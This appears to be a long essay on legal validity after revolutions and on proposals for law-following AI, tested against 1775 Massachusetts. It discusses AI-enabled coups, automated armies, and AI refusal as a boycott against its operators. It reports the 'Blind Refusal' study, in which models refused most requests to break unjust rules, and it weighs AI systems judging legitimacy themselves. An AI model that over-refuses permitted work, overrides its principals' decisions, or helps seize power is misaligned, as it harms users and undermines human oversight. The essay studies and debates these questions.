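The two countries still disagreed about when the states had become independent. In 1808 the US Supreme Court held that the states had been sovereign since they declared independence, and that the king had recognised their sovereignty in the 1783 peace treaty rather than granted it. In 1824 the Court of King's Bench in London used 1783 as the date, ruling that people born in America after the peace were not British subjects. Each ruling was correct within its own legal system, so Washington's soldiers in 1777 were serving a lawful government under American law but were rebels under British law.

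Hans Kelsen, a twentieth-century Austrian legal theorist, tried to explain what makes a constitution legally valid. Kay, in *The Illegality of the Constitution*, illustrates the problem with a city ordinance. The ordinance is valid under the city's charter, the charter under a state law, and the state law under a constitution, but nothing in the law makes the constitution itself valid. Kelsen said that lawyers presuppose a "basic norm", which tells them to treat the constitution as binding.

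Kelsen thought lawyers could presuppose this only where officials and the public generally obeyed the resulting laws. A revolution can therefore change the basic norm. If the rebels win and people obey their new constitution, lawyers start to treat it as the source of law. If they lose, their rebellion remains treason under the old constitution. Many ordinary rules can stay the same. Virginia kept the English common law in 1776, but its judges applied it on the authority of Virginia's convention instead of the king's.

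The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a similar account without the presupposition. In his view, what counts as law ultimately depends on what officials in fact accept. Kay applies this to the US Constitution, which was itself illegal under the law it replaced. Congress had told the convention of 1787 only to revise the Articles of Confederation, and any change to them needed the agreement of all thirteen state legislatures. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once conventions in nine states had approved it. Americans accepted it, and it became the highest law in the country.

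Judges have had to apply Kelsen's theory while a revolution was still going on. In July 1968 the Privy Council in London held that Smith's government in Rhodesia was unlawful because Britain was still trying to recover control. Two months later, Rhodesia's appeal court held that the government was lawful because it was in control and likely to remain so.

The Rhodesian judges did not have to decide whether Smith was right to declare independence, and they could not have used Kelsen's theory to do so. Kelsen described when lawyers treat rules as valid, which he insisted was separate from whether the rules were just. A cruel dictator who seizes power and keeps it can change the basic norm as thoroughly as George Washington did. If the Confederate armies had won the Civil War, South Carolina's secession would probably have become lawful in the same way, though its reasons for seceding would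 have been no better.

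## 2022 to 2026: law-following AI and the objection from 1776

Judges can use Kelsen's theory to decide which legal system is in force once a revolution has won or lost. Soldiers, clerks and jurors have to choose a side before then, and AI systems may soon do much of their work. In 2022 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who studies AI, began to argue online that such systems should obey the law even when the people they serve want them to break it. He developed the idea with Ramakrishnan and two other legal scholars in *Law-Following AI* (2025), which calls it "only a first step".

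### Henchmen

The proposal for law-following AI concerns AI agents, meaning systems that can do anything on a computer that a human expert can. No such system existed when the proposal was written, though AI has come much closer since. An agent is loyal if it consistently acts for the benefit of the person it serves and on that person's instructions. Its designers still have to decide what it does when that person orders something illegal or would profit from it. A law-following AI refuses to break the law. An "AI henchman" treats the law as a list of risks, and acts illegally when this helps the person it serves and it is likely to get away with it.

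O'Keefe and colleagues want designers to give AI agents a general disposition to follow the law, including finding the laws that apply and consulting lawyers in hard cases. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary, because language models can already read statutes and reason about them. Under their proposal, the law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. In the most sensitive settings, above all government, anyone who wanted to use an agent would first have to show that it follows the law.

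They worry about AI henchmen in government because the usual deterrents would not work on them. An official who breaks the law may go to prison or face a lawsuit, but an AI henchman has nothing to lose. They imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight and who insults a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue the system, because it is not a legal person. He can't sue the medical staff either, because the system deceived them, and in some states the government itself is immune.

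Their larger fear is tyranny. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse, whereas AI henchmen would not. The British government faced such refusals in 1774 and 1775, when jurors would not serve and a few officers would not sail to America.

However, a law-following AI would not have put the same obstacle in Britain's way. Such a system would reject a would-be dictator's unlawful orders, so the proposal guards against officials who break the law, but it does not guard against oppression by statute. The Suffolk jurors and the Earl of Effingham refused duties that the Crown considered lawful, and a system that read the law as the Crown did would have had no reason to refuse them.

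O'Keefe and colleagues cite the Revolution in support of their own view. They write that Americans rebelled partly to prevent lawless government, and their last footnote quotes Thomas Paine's line that "in free countries the law ought to be king". Paine wrote this in *Common Sense*, where he urged colonists to renounce their king, which British law treated as treason. The two positions are consistent because he meant the law that a free people makes for itself, and the colonists complained that Parliament's statutes were not that kind of law.

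### Which laws, whose reading and how strictly

O'Keefe and colleagues end with ten unanswered questions. They are unsure which laws an agent should follow. They think it is far more important for an agent not to commit murder, and for a government agent to respect the Constitution, than for an agent never to jaywalk. Requiring agents to obey every law might be too burdensome, and some new laws will probably be needed for AI.

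They also ask how an agent should decide what the law requires. An agent that relied on its own legal reasoning might reach eccentric conclusions and upset the legal order by acting on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, so an agent could not treat an act as legal because it expected to bribe the judge, hide the evidence or get a presidential pardon. But courts never rule on many of the rules that bind a government. The method also assumes agreement about which court has the last word, which Britain and Massachusetts did not have.

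A related danger is that one judge could change the behaviour of every law-following AI in the country with a single ruling. To avoid this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country hear such cases first. Juries gave the colonies a cruder protection against central control of the law, since a jury in Virginia or Boston could refuse to apply it as London wished.

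They say there are probably cases, at least for some laws, in which an agent may do something it thinks is probably illegal. Societies do not expect perfect compliance, and it can be hard to predict how a law applies. They add that "some amount of disobedience is likely necessary for the evolution of legal systems", citing Bart Custers's argument that perfect enforcement by technology would hold this evolution back.

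This is a large concession, though it leaves open who should disobey. Perhaps people could go on breaking bad laws while their AI systems obeyed. That would work if people could still organise, publish and travel without AI. If they came to rely on it for most of their work, systems that refused to help with anything illegal would make disobedience much harder.

### Filan's objection and Davidson's answers

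Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, studies how a small group could use AI to seize power. He worries particularly about robot armies, because current US law might not stop the government from programming them simply to obey the president. Like O'Keefe, he wants such systems to be loyal to the law instead of to one person.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of his podcast, Daniel Filan objected that a country can follow its laws too closely. He pointed out that the United States exists because part of Britain illegally broke away from the rest, and he thought it was probably good that parts of states could sometimes do this. He added that the law is often less clear than people hope, and joked that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force was constitutional, since the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force.

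Davidson agreed that nobody should want AI to make today's rules permanent. He had thought that a sensible version of law-following would leave enough room for change, because people could still amend the law and a state might even have a legitimate way to leave. But he conceded to Filan that even a nuanced version might "actually lock in too much". He said he had not thought much about how much good past lawbreaking had done.

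He was right to make that concession, because a procedure for changing the law helps only the people who can use it. On Hutchinson's view, the colonists could leave the empire only with the permission of a Parliament in which they had no vote.

Davidson then imagined California declaring independence illegally, with its own AI systems and most of the country in support. If the government has already automated its army, that army will either put down the secession or stand aside, and its designers will have decided which, perhaps without meaning to. He saw no neutral design, and an army that just obeys its commander is no exception. Deciding this in advance is the biggest difference from 1775, when thousands of soldiers, jurors and farmers made up their own minds and could change them as events unfolded.

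Davidson offered Filan two ways of handling such a crisis. The first was to tell the AI to be wise and do what is best for the broad future. That instruction might have helped the Americans, but the AI would no longer be following the law, because it would be deciding which rebellions deserved to succeed. The second was to have the AI predict what the judges of the Supreme Court would decide if they were acting in good faith. He added the good-faith condition because otherwise the AI would join a coup whenever the judges did. The condition deals with corrupt judges, but honest judges can also uphold an unjust law, and an honest judge in London would have ruled against independence in 1776.

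Filan's example favours the objection because most people now approve of the American secession. South Carolina in 1860 and Rhodesia in 1965 also broke away illegally, and machines that refused to help them would have done good. The American case shows that a machine that always followed the law would sometimes be on the wrong side, but not that a machine free to choose its side would be right more often.

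### Laws too unjust to follow

Some supporters of law-following AI would let it disobey the worst laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), whose seventeen authors include O'Keefe, surveys research on using law to guide AI systems. It treats compliance with law as a minimum standard that other ethical requirements should supplement, and it says a well-designed system "will not comply" with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. In 1775, such a system would have refused to comply with the slave laws of all thirteen colonies.

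They do not settle less extreme cases. One of their examples is a tax law that harms a minority with too little political power to challenge it democratically. This resembles the colonists' complaint, although the colonists' taxes were light and much of the harm they feared lay in the future.

Kolt and colleagues say that people's ability to resist the law is useful, and that AI systems that never resisted it or contested its accepted meaning could create worse problems. But they also warn that a system that picks which laws to follow could make the law less certain, apply it unequally, and eventually weaken the rule of law. One response they suggest is to align AI with universal human rights in international law. That standard would justify resisting slavery much more easily than resisting a tax of threepence a pound on tea.

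Their reasons for trusting the law also suggest a reply to Filan. They value legal rules mainly because, in democracies, legitimate and publicly accountable institutions make them. O'Keefe and his co-authors likewise emphasise democratically enacted laws. Neither argument gives an AI much reason to obey a legislature that the people under it cannot elect, so a defender could say that the proposal was never meant for a case like 1775. But somebody has to decide whether a government is democratic enough to qualify, and Whately thought that Parliament represented Boston even though Bostonians could not elect it.

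### Refusal without resistance

AI companies have written their own rules for when their models should disobey. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its AI model, Claude. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, in a passage quoted in the California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Claude should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The test is legitimacy, so Claude could have grounds to refuse a legal order.

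Joe Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself at Yale Law School in March, explained how far this refusal may go. Claude may object, protest and withhold its work, which he called "a kind of boycott". It may not copy itself out of the company's control, interfere with its training, or resist a legitimate decision by Anthropic to correct it or shut it down. Claude may therefore refuse on grounds of conscience, as the Earl of Effingham did, but may not rebel, as Charles Lee did when he became a general on the American side.

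Britain could easily replace Effingham, but an AI model that did most of an army's work could stop a war by refusing. Carlsmith recognises this problem. He says that a boycott's power grows with the boycotters' share of the labour, and that AI systems doing all the work might be able to shut down whole institutions. He also warns that refusing is not always safe, because a system that stops halfway through an effort to prevent an attack may let it happen.

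Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of using a document like Claude's constitution. A model could treat it as law and always ask what the text requires. Or training could give the model the values the text describes, so that it is honest without checking whether the text demands honesty. Anthropic takes the second approach. Carlsmith thinks the first is simpler and in some ways more coherent, but he worries about the character of a model that does whatever a document says. If someone rewrote the document to order the murder of babies, such a model would obey. An AI that followed every law without exception would have the same weakness.

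OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the Model Spec, the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to Kolt and colleagues, a 2025 version required models to comply with applicable laws and ranked its rules in a "chain of command". They add that this ranking left difficult questions about which rules or values a model should put first. A request for help breaking an unjust law could raise such a question, because obeying the law might conflict with the model's other values.

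### The blind refusal experiment

Written principles do not show how models behave. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested what models do when a user wants to break a rule that does not deserve obedience. The paper uses "blind refusal" to mean refusing to help break a rule regardless of whether the rule is defensible.

They sorted the reasons for breaking a rule into four groups. The authority may have no right to make the rule, the rule may be indefensible, officials may apply it unfairly, or the rule may be sound but the user may have a good reason for an exception. They also added control cases, in which the rule is fair and a model ought to refuse. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and sports clubs.

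Gemini 3 Pro, an AI model, wrote 1,290 requests in the style of ordinary users. In one, a journalist under an authoritarian government wants to get around the censors. Each user asks for help breaking the rule itself, not for help writing a complaint or finding a lawyer. Automated checks removed implausible stories, requests that involved forgery, and cases where a politically moderate, impartial person would not immediately agree that the rule was unjust. Two human reviewers then checked 200 of the cases and approved 98%.

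Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5.4 also classified the answers, without being told which model had written them. An answer counted as help only if the user could act on it. Everything else counted as refusal, including long, sympathetic answers that sent the user to legal channels. Two people checked 200 of the classifications and agreed with nearly all of them.

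| Type of case | Answers that helped |
|---|---|
| Control cases, where the rule is fair | 4.2% |
| All cases where the rule does not deserve obedience | 24.6% |
| Illegitimate authority | 32.9% |
| Justified exception to a sound rule | 22.7% |

The models refused in 75.4% of the 19,430 answers about rules that did not deserve obedience. They distinguished these rules from fair ones only slightly. Caution about dangerous information explains only some of the refusals. More than half of the requests called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as knowledge of computer security, but the models also refused 59.6% of the others.

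The model considered whether the rule was binding in 57.5% of all answers and 56.5% of refusals, so most refusals were not blind in the ordinary sense. An answer could count even if the model decided that the rule was binding. The human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 counted too many answers, so the true figures are probably lower.

Models varied widely. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to break bad rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to break fair ones, so it was more permissive but not much more discerning. The GPT-5.4 models helped with only 8 to 11% of requests to break bad rules, and the versions that reasoned at length before answering did no better. Pattison and colleagues thought the Gemini and Claude models did best, though none often helped break bad rules while firmly refusing to help break fair ones.

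Some of these refusals may not have been mistakes. The experimenters knew each story was true because they had stipulated it, whereas a model in ordinary use is given only one side. Agreeing that a rule is unjust and suggesting a legal challenge is also respectable advice, much like James Otis's advice to petition against a void tax and pay it in the meantime. But this advice would do little to help the journalist, whose government controls the courts as well as the press.

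The experiment provides little evidence about how models would treat rebellion. Only 128 of the 1,290 cases involved illegitimate authority, and only 24 of those concerned a national government. The users wanted to get around a particular rule, not overthrow whoever had made it, so a model that helps the journalist might still refuse to help plan an uprising. The models also only wrote answers, whereas an agent that can move money or operate weapons raises harder questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released newer models, and the percentages may not hold for them.

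One of Pattison and colleagues' examples is close to the American case. People in a colonial territory face land-use rules from a distant legislature in which they have no representatives. The researchers list this as a justified exception to a valid rule, the family in which models helped least often. John Adams would have said that the legislature had no authority to make the rule. Classifying the case either way means taking a side in the dispute between Hutchinson and the Massachusetts House.

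A realistic request from 1775 would probably not have passed the automated checks. They removed any case in which a reasonable person could plausibly defend the rule, and Daniel Leonard had defended Parliament in seventeen newspaper letters. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how models respond when the injustice is open to dispute.

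## A law-following AI of 1775: a worked case

The refusal experiment left out injustices that reasonable people dispute, so it did not cover the American quarrel. This section instead uses a thought experiment in which colonial printers, merchants, committees and generals all have AI agents as capable as a good human clerk or lawyer, and 1775 is otherwise unchanged. The answers below are reasoned guesses, not test results.

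Suppose each agent does what its user asks unless its design tells it to refuse. Four designs cover most of what people have proposed:

- The statute design obeys Parliament's statutes as written and treats anything they don't forbid as allowed.
- The court design predicts how a court would rule, the method that O'Keefe and colleagues find more appealing than leaving an agent to its own reading of the law.
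- The objecting design obeys the law as the London courts read it but may also decline lawful work that it judges wrong. Like the AI that Joe Carlsmith describes, it may not sabotage, deceive or resist correction.
- The legitimacy design decides for itself whether a government has the right to rule, and acts on its answer.

The AI receives six requests. Early in 1775, a Boston printer wants to publish a pamphlet against Parliament's taxes, and a merchant wants to organise a boycott of British goods. In early April, the Provincial Congress wants to hide gunpowder it has bought for the militia at Concord. General Gage, whom Lord Dartmouth has urged to arrest the Congress's leaders, wants to seize Samuel Adams and send him to England for trial. The following winter, a Virginia planter on the rebel side wants to recover a man caught on his way to join Lord Dunmore. In June 1776, the Continental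 Congress wants a draft of the Declaration.

| Request | Statute design | Court design: King's Bench | Court design: Massachusetts jury | Objecting design | Legitimacy design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print the pamphlet | Helps | Helps if the tone is mild | Helps | Helps if the tone is mild | Helps |
| Organise the boycott | Helps, but calls no town meetings | Probably refuses | Helps | Probably refuses | Helps, without threats |
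| Hide the powder | Probably helps | Refuses | Helps | Refuses | Could go either way |
| Arrest Adams | Refuses before the fighting, helps after it | Helps, given sworn evidence | Refuses | Probably declines | Probably refuses |
| Draft the Declaration | Refuses | Refuses | Helps | Refuses | Could go either way |
| Return the fugitive | Probably helps | Probably helps | Probably refuses | Declines | Refuses |

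The last two columns assume that the machine has roughly the moral views of a modern reader, which is a large assumption for 1775.

### Parliament's words

The statute design is surprisingly useful to the patriots, because Parliament had not banned much of what they were doing. Nobody had needed a licence to print since 1695, and judges had mostly created the crime of seditious libel. In the winter of 1765 the same machine would have refused the pamphlet, because the Stamp Act taxed pamphlets and almost nobody was selling the stamped paper. No statute made anyone buy British goods, so the machine could write a boycott pledge. It could not call a town meeting to adopt the pledge, because the Massachusetts Government Act forbade most town meetings without the governor's permission.

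Whether the AI could legally hide the powder is a closer question. The Treason Act punished people who levied war on the king, and in early April 1775 nobody had. Matthew Hale, the seventeenth-century judge, had written that providing weapons for a rebellion was not yet levying war, though it might sometimes prove a plot against the king's life. An AI that followed only the wording of the act could therefore hide the powder, but it could not draft the Declaration fourteen months later, because the men it would be helping were already running an army.

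The same literal reading protects Adams at first. An act of 1354 barred the imprisonment of any man, "of what Estate or Condition that he be", without due process of law. Before Lexington, the Crown could call Adams a traitor only by relying on the judges' broad view of what counts as war. After Lexington, he was a leader of people fighting the king's troops, and Henry VIII's statute allowed the Crown to try him in England.

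The act of 1354 probably would not protect the fugitive, even though it covered men of any condition. Virginia's law let people seize runaways, and the AI would probably count that as due process, because Parliament had left the colonies' slave laws alone and had itself passed an act in 1732 that let creditors seize enslaved people for debt.

### King's Bench or a Massachusetts jury

The court of King's Bench was more dangerous to the patriots than Parliament's statutes were. In June 1775 the London radical John Horne advertised a collection for the families of Americans "murdered by the king's troops" at Lexington and Concord. King's Bench tried him for seditious libel in 1777, and he went to prison for a year. Richard Price's much longer attack on the war brought no prosecution, so a law-following AI that predicted this court's rulings would probably have printed a calm pamphlet and asked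 the author to tone down an angry one.

Boycotts carried a similar risk. In 1721 English judges convicted a group of tailors of conspiracy for agreeing to refuse work below a certain wage, although each could lawfully have refused it alone. Judges might have treated an agreement not to buy the same way, and Gage had already proclaimed an earlier boycott pledge unlawful. Judges would also have taken the powder as evidence of a treasonable plot.

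King's Bench probably would not have helped the fugitive, despite Somerset's case. Lord Mansfield had said in that case that slavery needed positive law, and Virginia had many such laws. Dunmore had promised freedom by proclamation, but in *Campbell v Hall* (1774) Mansfield held that the king could not tax Grenada on his own authority after granting it an assembly. By the same reasoning, the king's governor could hardly repeal Virginia's slave code by proclamation.

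A Massachusetts jury would reverse nearly all of these answers. Colonial jurors had a famous example in the 1735 trial of John Peter Zenger, a New York printer whom the jury acquitted of seditious libel although the judge left it little legal room to do so. Boston jurors would have seen Gage's prisoner as a kidnapping victim. They might well have freed the fugitive too, since John Adams recalled that he had never known a Massachusetts jury to find that a Black person was a slave. But the planter lived in Virginia, where a jury of his neighbours would have sent the fugitive back.

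Even "a Massachusetts jury" is ambiguous. Under the act of 1774 the sheriff chose the jurors, while under the old practice the towns did, and the two methods would have produced very different juries. The AI would have to decide whether the act was valid before it could predict which jurors would decide that question. By 1775 the Superior Court had stopped working anyway because nobody would serve.

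O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American federal judges already make predictions of this kind. When a case depends on a state's law and the state's courts have not settled the point, the judge predicts how the state's highest court would rule. That works because everyone agrees which court is the highest. In 1775, an AI would have had to side with either Britain or the colonists to decide which court's rulings to predict.

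### Declining and judging

The objecting design obeys the law but can refuse legal requests it judges wrong. It refuses the patriots' requests because they are illegal, and Gage's and the planter's because it judges them wrong, which leaves it little to do besides print mild pamphlets. Its refusals are still some help to Adams and the fugitive, but it could only decline to look for Adams, not send a rider to Lexington to warn him.

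Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine must give reasons when it refuses. If it refuses because an act is illegal or unethical, they would let the user overrule it unless the act endangers other people. The user would have to understand the violation and accept liability for it. One of their examples is a robot taxi whose passenger forces it to make an illegal U-turn on the way to a hospital.

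Under this rule, the AI would have helped draft the Declaration in 1776, because the signers pledged their lives and fortunes, about as much liability as anyone can accept. It would probably have refused to help move the powder, which endangered others. But Gage could also have overridden an ethical objection to arresting Adams, at far less risk to himself, because his own government would have judged him. The override is meant to keep people in charge, but as Gage's case shows, it gives the most freedom to those whom the courts will forgive.

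The legitimacy design's answers depend on its theory of legitimacy. If a legitimate government must give its subjects some regular control over it, then Parliament had little right to rewrite the government of Massachusetts, and the machine should refuse to help Gage. But a legitimate Provincial Congress could still be wrong to arm itself in a way likely to start a war, so the machine might refuse to help with the powder as well. It might draft a declaration for Massachusetts but not for Georgia, or agree to write everything except the complaints about "domestic insurrections" and "savages". It would refuse the planter because his slaves had no control over him. A machine that took its theory from Thomas Hutchinson would have helped Gage.

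### One machine on both sides

A single refusal would hardly have mattered, because the printer could have found another way to write his pamphlet and Gage could have written his own warrants. Refusals matter much more once people depend on AIs and most of those AIs are copies of a few models. This is a realistic worry, since Carlsmith counted only three or four leading AI companies in March 2026.

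Suppose one model served both Gage's headquarters and the Provincial Congress. If it judged legality by predicting how King's Bench would rule, it would give the army its payrolls, maps and lists of suspects, but refuse to help the committees with powder or boycotts. If it predicted a Massachusetts jury's verdict instead, it would give the committees everything they asked for and would not help Gage arrest anyone. The designer would have done much to decide the war by choosing a court, perhaps years earlier and without thinking about America.

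A Crown with obedient machines would have avoided most of the trouble it had with people. The Stamp Act failed because crowds frightened the distributors into resigning, which machines would not have done. Colonists could still have refused to buy the stamps or smashed the machines. Obedient machines could also have opened letters, traced who was meeting whom and, with robot bodies, marched to Concord. Tom Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society would not cooperate with it. Gage had much the same difficulty in the autumn of 1774. Davidson thinks capable AI could change this by replacing the people who refuse.

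AI soldiers that could refuse to fight would have given the Crown a different problem. The army lost Effingham and a few others, each for his own reasons, and went on fighting. But copies of one model would mostly reach the same judgment on the same evidence, so the Crown might have lost its whole army at once or kept all of it. Whoever trained the model would have decided whether the army fought.

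Standing aside would not have been neutral for the machines either. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to succeed, so a minority can win if nobody visibly opposes it. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10% of the machines if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. In Massachusetts in April 1775, inaction by all the machines would have favoured the militia, because it had more people willing to fight without them.

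Davidson also suggests putting two companies' systems in each military robot, so that one controls it and the other can shut it down. This would restore a little of the disagreement that existed among Britain's officers. The effect may be smaller than it seems, because modern models are all closely related through their training on the web, as Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out in *Introducing talkie*. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the blunter remedy of banning all or nearly all government use of AI agents. They take no firm position but are sceptical, partly because foreign rivals might not hold back, a worry that a British minister would have had about France.

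### What the machine could have known

In 1775, much of what makes the Revolution look right to later readers had not happened yet. An AI could not have known that France would join the war, that Washington would give up his command, that Britain would free the slaves in its empire before the United States freed its own, or how many casualties the war would cause.

It would also have had little current news. A ship usually took a month or more to cross the Atlantic, and Congress learned only in November 1775 that the king had refused its petition. The two sides collected conflicting sworn statements about who fired first at Lexington, and historians still don't know. An AI in Concord and a copy of it in Gage's headquarters would have received opposite accounts, so the same design for judging legitimacy could have led them to back opposing armies.

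The AI would have had access to the Declaratory Act and the Coercive Acts, which Parliament had published. These were the best evidence that the colonists lived under power they could not check. An AI designed to judge whether Parliament had a right to this power would therefore have had better evidence to work from than one told to do whatever was best for the future.

### Models trained on old text

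A machine built in 1775 would also have learned from the writing of its time. Researchers have begun to train language models only on text from before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published between 1700 and 1913. The training text includes a collection of pamphlets from the American Revolution, edited by the historian Bernard Bailyn, but it supplies only about 80,000 tokens. Most of the text comes from the nineteenth century, so TypewriterLM is not a model of a colonist. The other historical models in the paper's comparison have cutoff dates between 1875 and 1930.

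A model with a 1775 cutoff would have much less training text. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs 20 tokens of text for each of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, calculates that a million words would support only about a hundred thousand parameters, whereas TypewriterLM has more than seven billion.

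These models offer some evidence about foresight. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on English text from before 1931, then measured how well it predicted the words in nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war. A larger model might forecast better, but none of this evidence suggests that an AI of 1775 would have foreseen much more than the people who wrote its training text.

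The evidence about values is harder to interpret. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to predict how one of two models, talkie or GPT-5.5, would complete unfinished sentences about moral questions, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. Before and after the task, participants rated how much their predecessors a century ago had valued being kind and honest. On a seven-point scale, the average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group, so talkie made the past look worse. The experiment does not measure how far morals have changed, because the researchers picked twelve sentences from about 420 candidates and used one chosen answer from each model. They also warn that talkie's answers do not establish what people in 1930 believed. The models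 differ in size and training as well as date. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers a modern twin with the same architecture, which would make a fairer comparison.

Later knowledge and manners also get into these models. Talkie could name the president of 1936 because the filters had missed some newer text. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade Talkie's answers while they trained it to follow instructions, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. If such a model refused to return a fugitive, the refusal might come from the modern grader rather than the old books. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building the training answers almost entirely from words in the historical source passages.

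*History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) says that models trained only on text from before a chosen date reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of the period more reliably than modern models do. It also reports a warning that these models inherit the gaps in the archives. In 1775 planters, lawyers and clergymen published a great deal, while enslaved people and the Native nations published very little. If a model were trained on Virginia's newspapers, its training data would include hundreds of advertisements for runaways, written by their owners.

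So the objecting and legitimacy designs might have returned the fugitive. This isn't certain, because slavery already had critics. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, condemned it in 1774 and published a pamphlet against the American patriots the next year. An AI with Wesley's values would have refused to help either the planter or Congress.

### The case for a machine that refuses the patriots

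An AI willing to help the patriots would need a rule that distinguished them from other rebels. The rule might be to help people who have long governed themselves, are subject to a distant legislature in which they have no vote, and fear what it will do next. Rhodesia's white settlers could have claimed all of this in 1965, and South Carolina's secessionists could have claimed much of it in 1860. Requiring rebels to treat everyone as equals would exclude both groups, but it would also exclude Virginia in 1776.

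The machine would also have to apply its rule to what rebels told it, and rebels with a bad cause rarely admit it. Suppose a hundred groups ask for help with an armed rising, and ten of them have a just cause. A machine that recognises nine of those ten and wrongly accepts one in five of the rest will help nine just risings and eighteen unjust ones. These numbers are invented, but wherever unjust rebels greatly outnumber just ones, even a fairly good judge of causes will help more of the wrong groups than the right ones.

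Human rebels make mistakes too, but usually not all at once. Even if Charles Lee was wrong to change sides, Britain lost only one retired officer. But if a model used throughout the empire made the same mistake, every copy might change sides in the same week, before anybody had time to find the error. Carlsmith says the science of shaping an AI's character is nowhere near rigorous enough for decisions with such high stakes, which is a good reason not to let an AI decide who should govern.

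Refusing leaves the decision with people. The patriots wrote, armed and organised without machines, and they won. They could have done the same if they had machines that would not help, and those machines could have obeyed the new government's laws once it was in control. But nobody can undo a war that a machine wrongly helped to start. This argument is strongest for the powder and the Declaration, and weak for the pamphlet, which a reader could reject.

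### The case against

The patriots could manage without AI only if the Crown had to as well. An AI that follows the law as King's Bench interprets it would refuse to help the patriots with gunpowder but would help General Gage find Samuel Adams. It helps whoever makes the law, even if its designer thinks of it as politically neutral.

The government can also change the law. The statute design gives the patriots a fair amount of room because Parliament had left gaps, but Parliament could have closed them quickly. It passed all four Coercive Acts in about nine weeks. An act against political pamphlets would have stopped every law-following press in America on the day it took effect, without the government having to find a juror willing to convict.

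Some proposals for enforcing law-following would go further. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government AI agents might refuse to deal with any agent not verified as law-following, and that chips might run only certified agents. These measures would hinder criminals in a country with fair laws, but in 1775 they would have let London shut down a Boston printer's machine from across the Atlantic.

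Lawful reform often depends on the possibility of unlawful resistance. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act partly because nobody would administer it and merchants were losing trade. If machines had sold the stamps and refused to help organise the boycott, ministers would have had much less reason to listen to petitions. Anyone who says the colonists should have kept to peaceful methods needs to explain why those methods would have worked against a government that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

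The worry about repeated mistakes applies to obedience as well. A human slave-catcher might be lazy, take a bribe or feel sorry for the man he was chasing, but a machine that followed Virginia's law would have returned every fugitive it found on the roads to Dunmore's camp. A designer can and should prevent this by forbidding the machine to enforce slavery. But the machine would then already be judging some laws too unjust to obey, and the designer would have to decide whether the laws Gage was enforcing are among them.

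The best case for a machine that refuses to supply the patriots with gunpowder therefore also requires it to refuse to arrest their leaders or return their escaped slaves. The objecting design comes closest to this, provided that Gage and the planter cannot override it and that its values are better than those of most people who published in 1775. It would still have a great deal of power. If the army could not move without its machines, their refusal to arrest Adams might have ended British rule in Massachusetts without any fighting.
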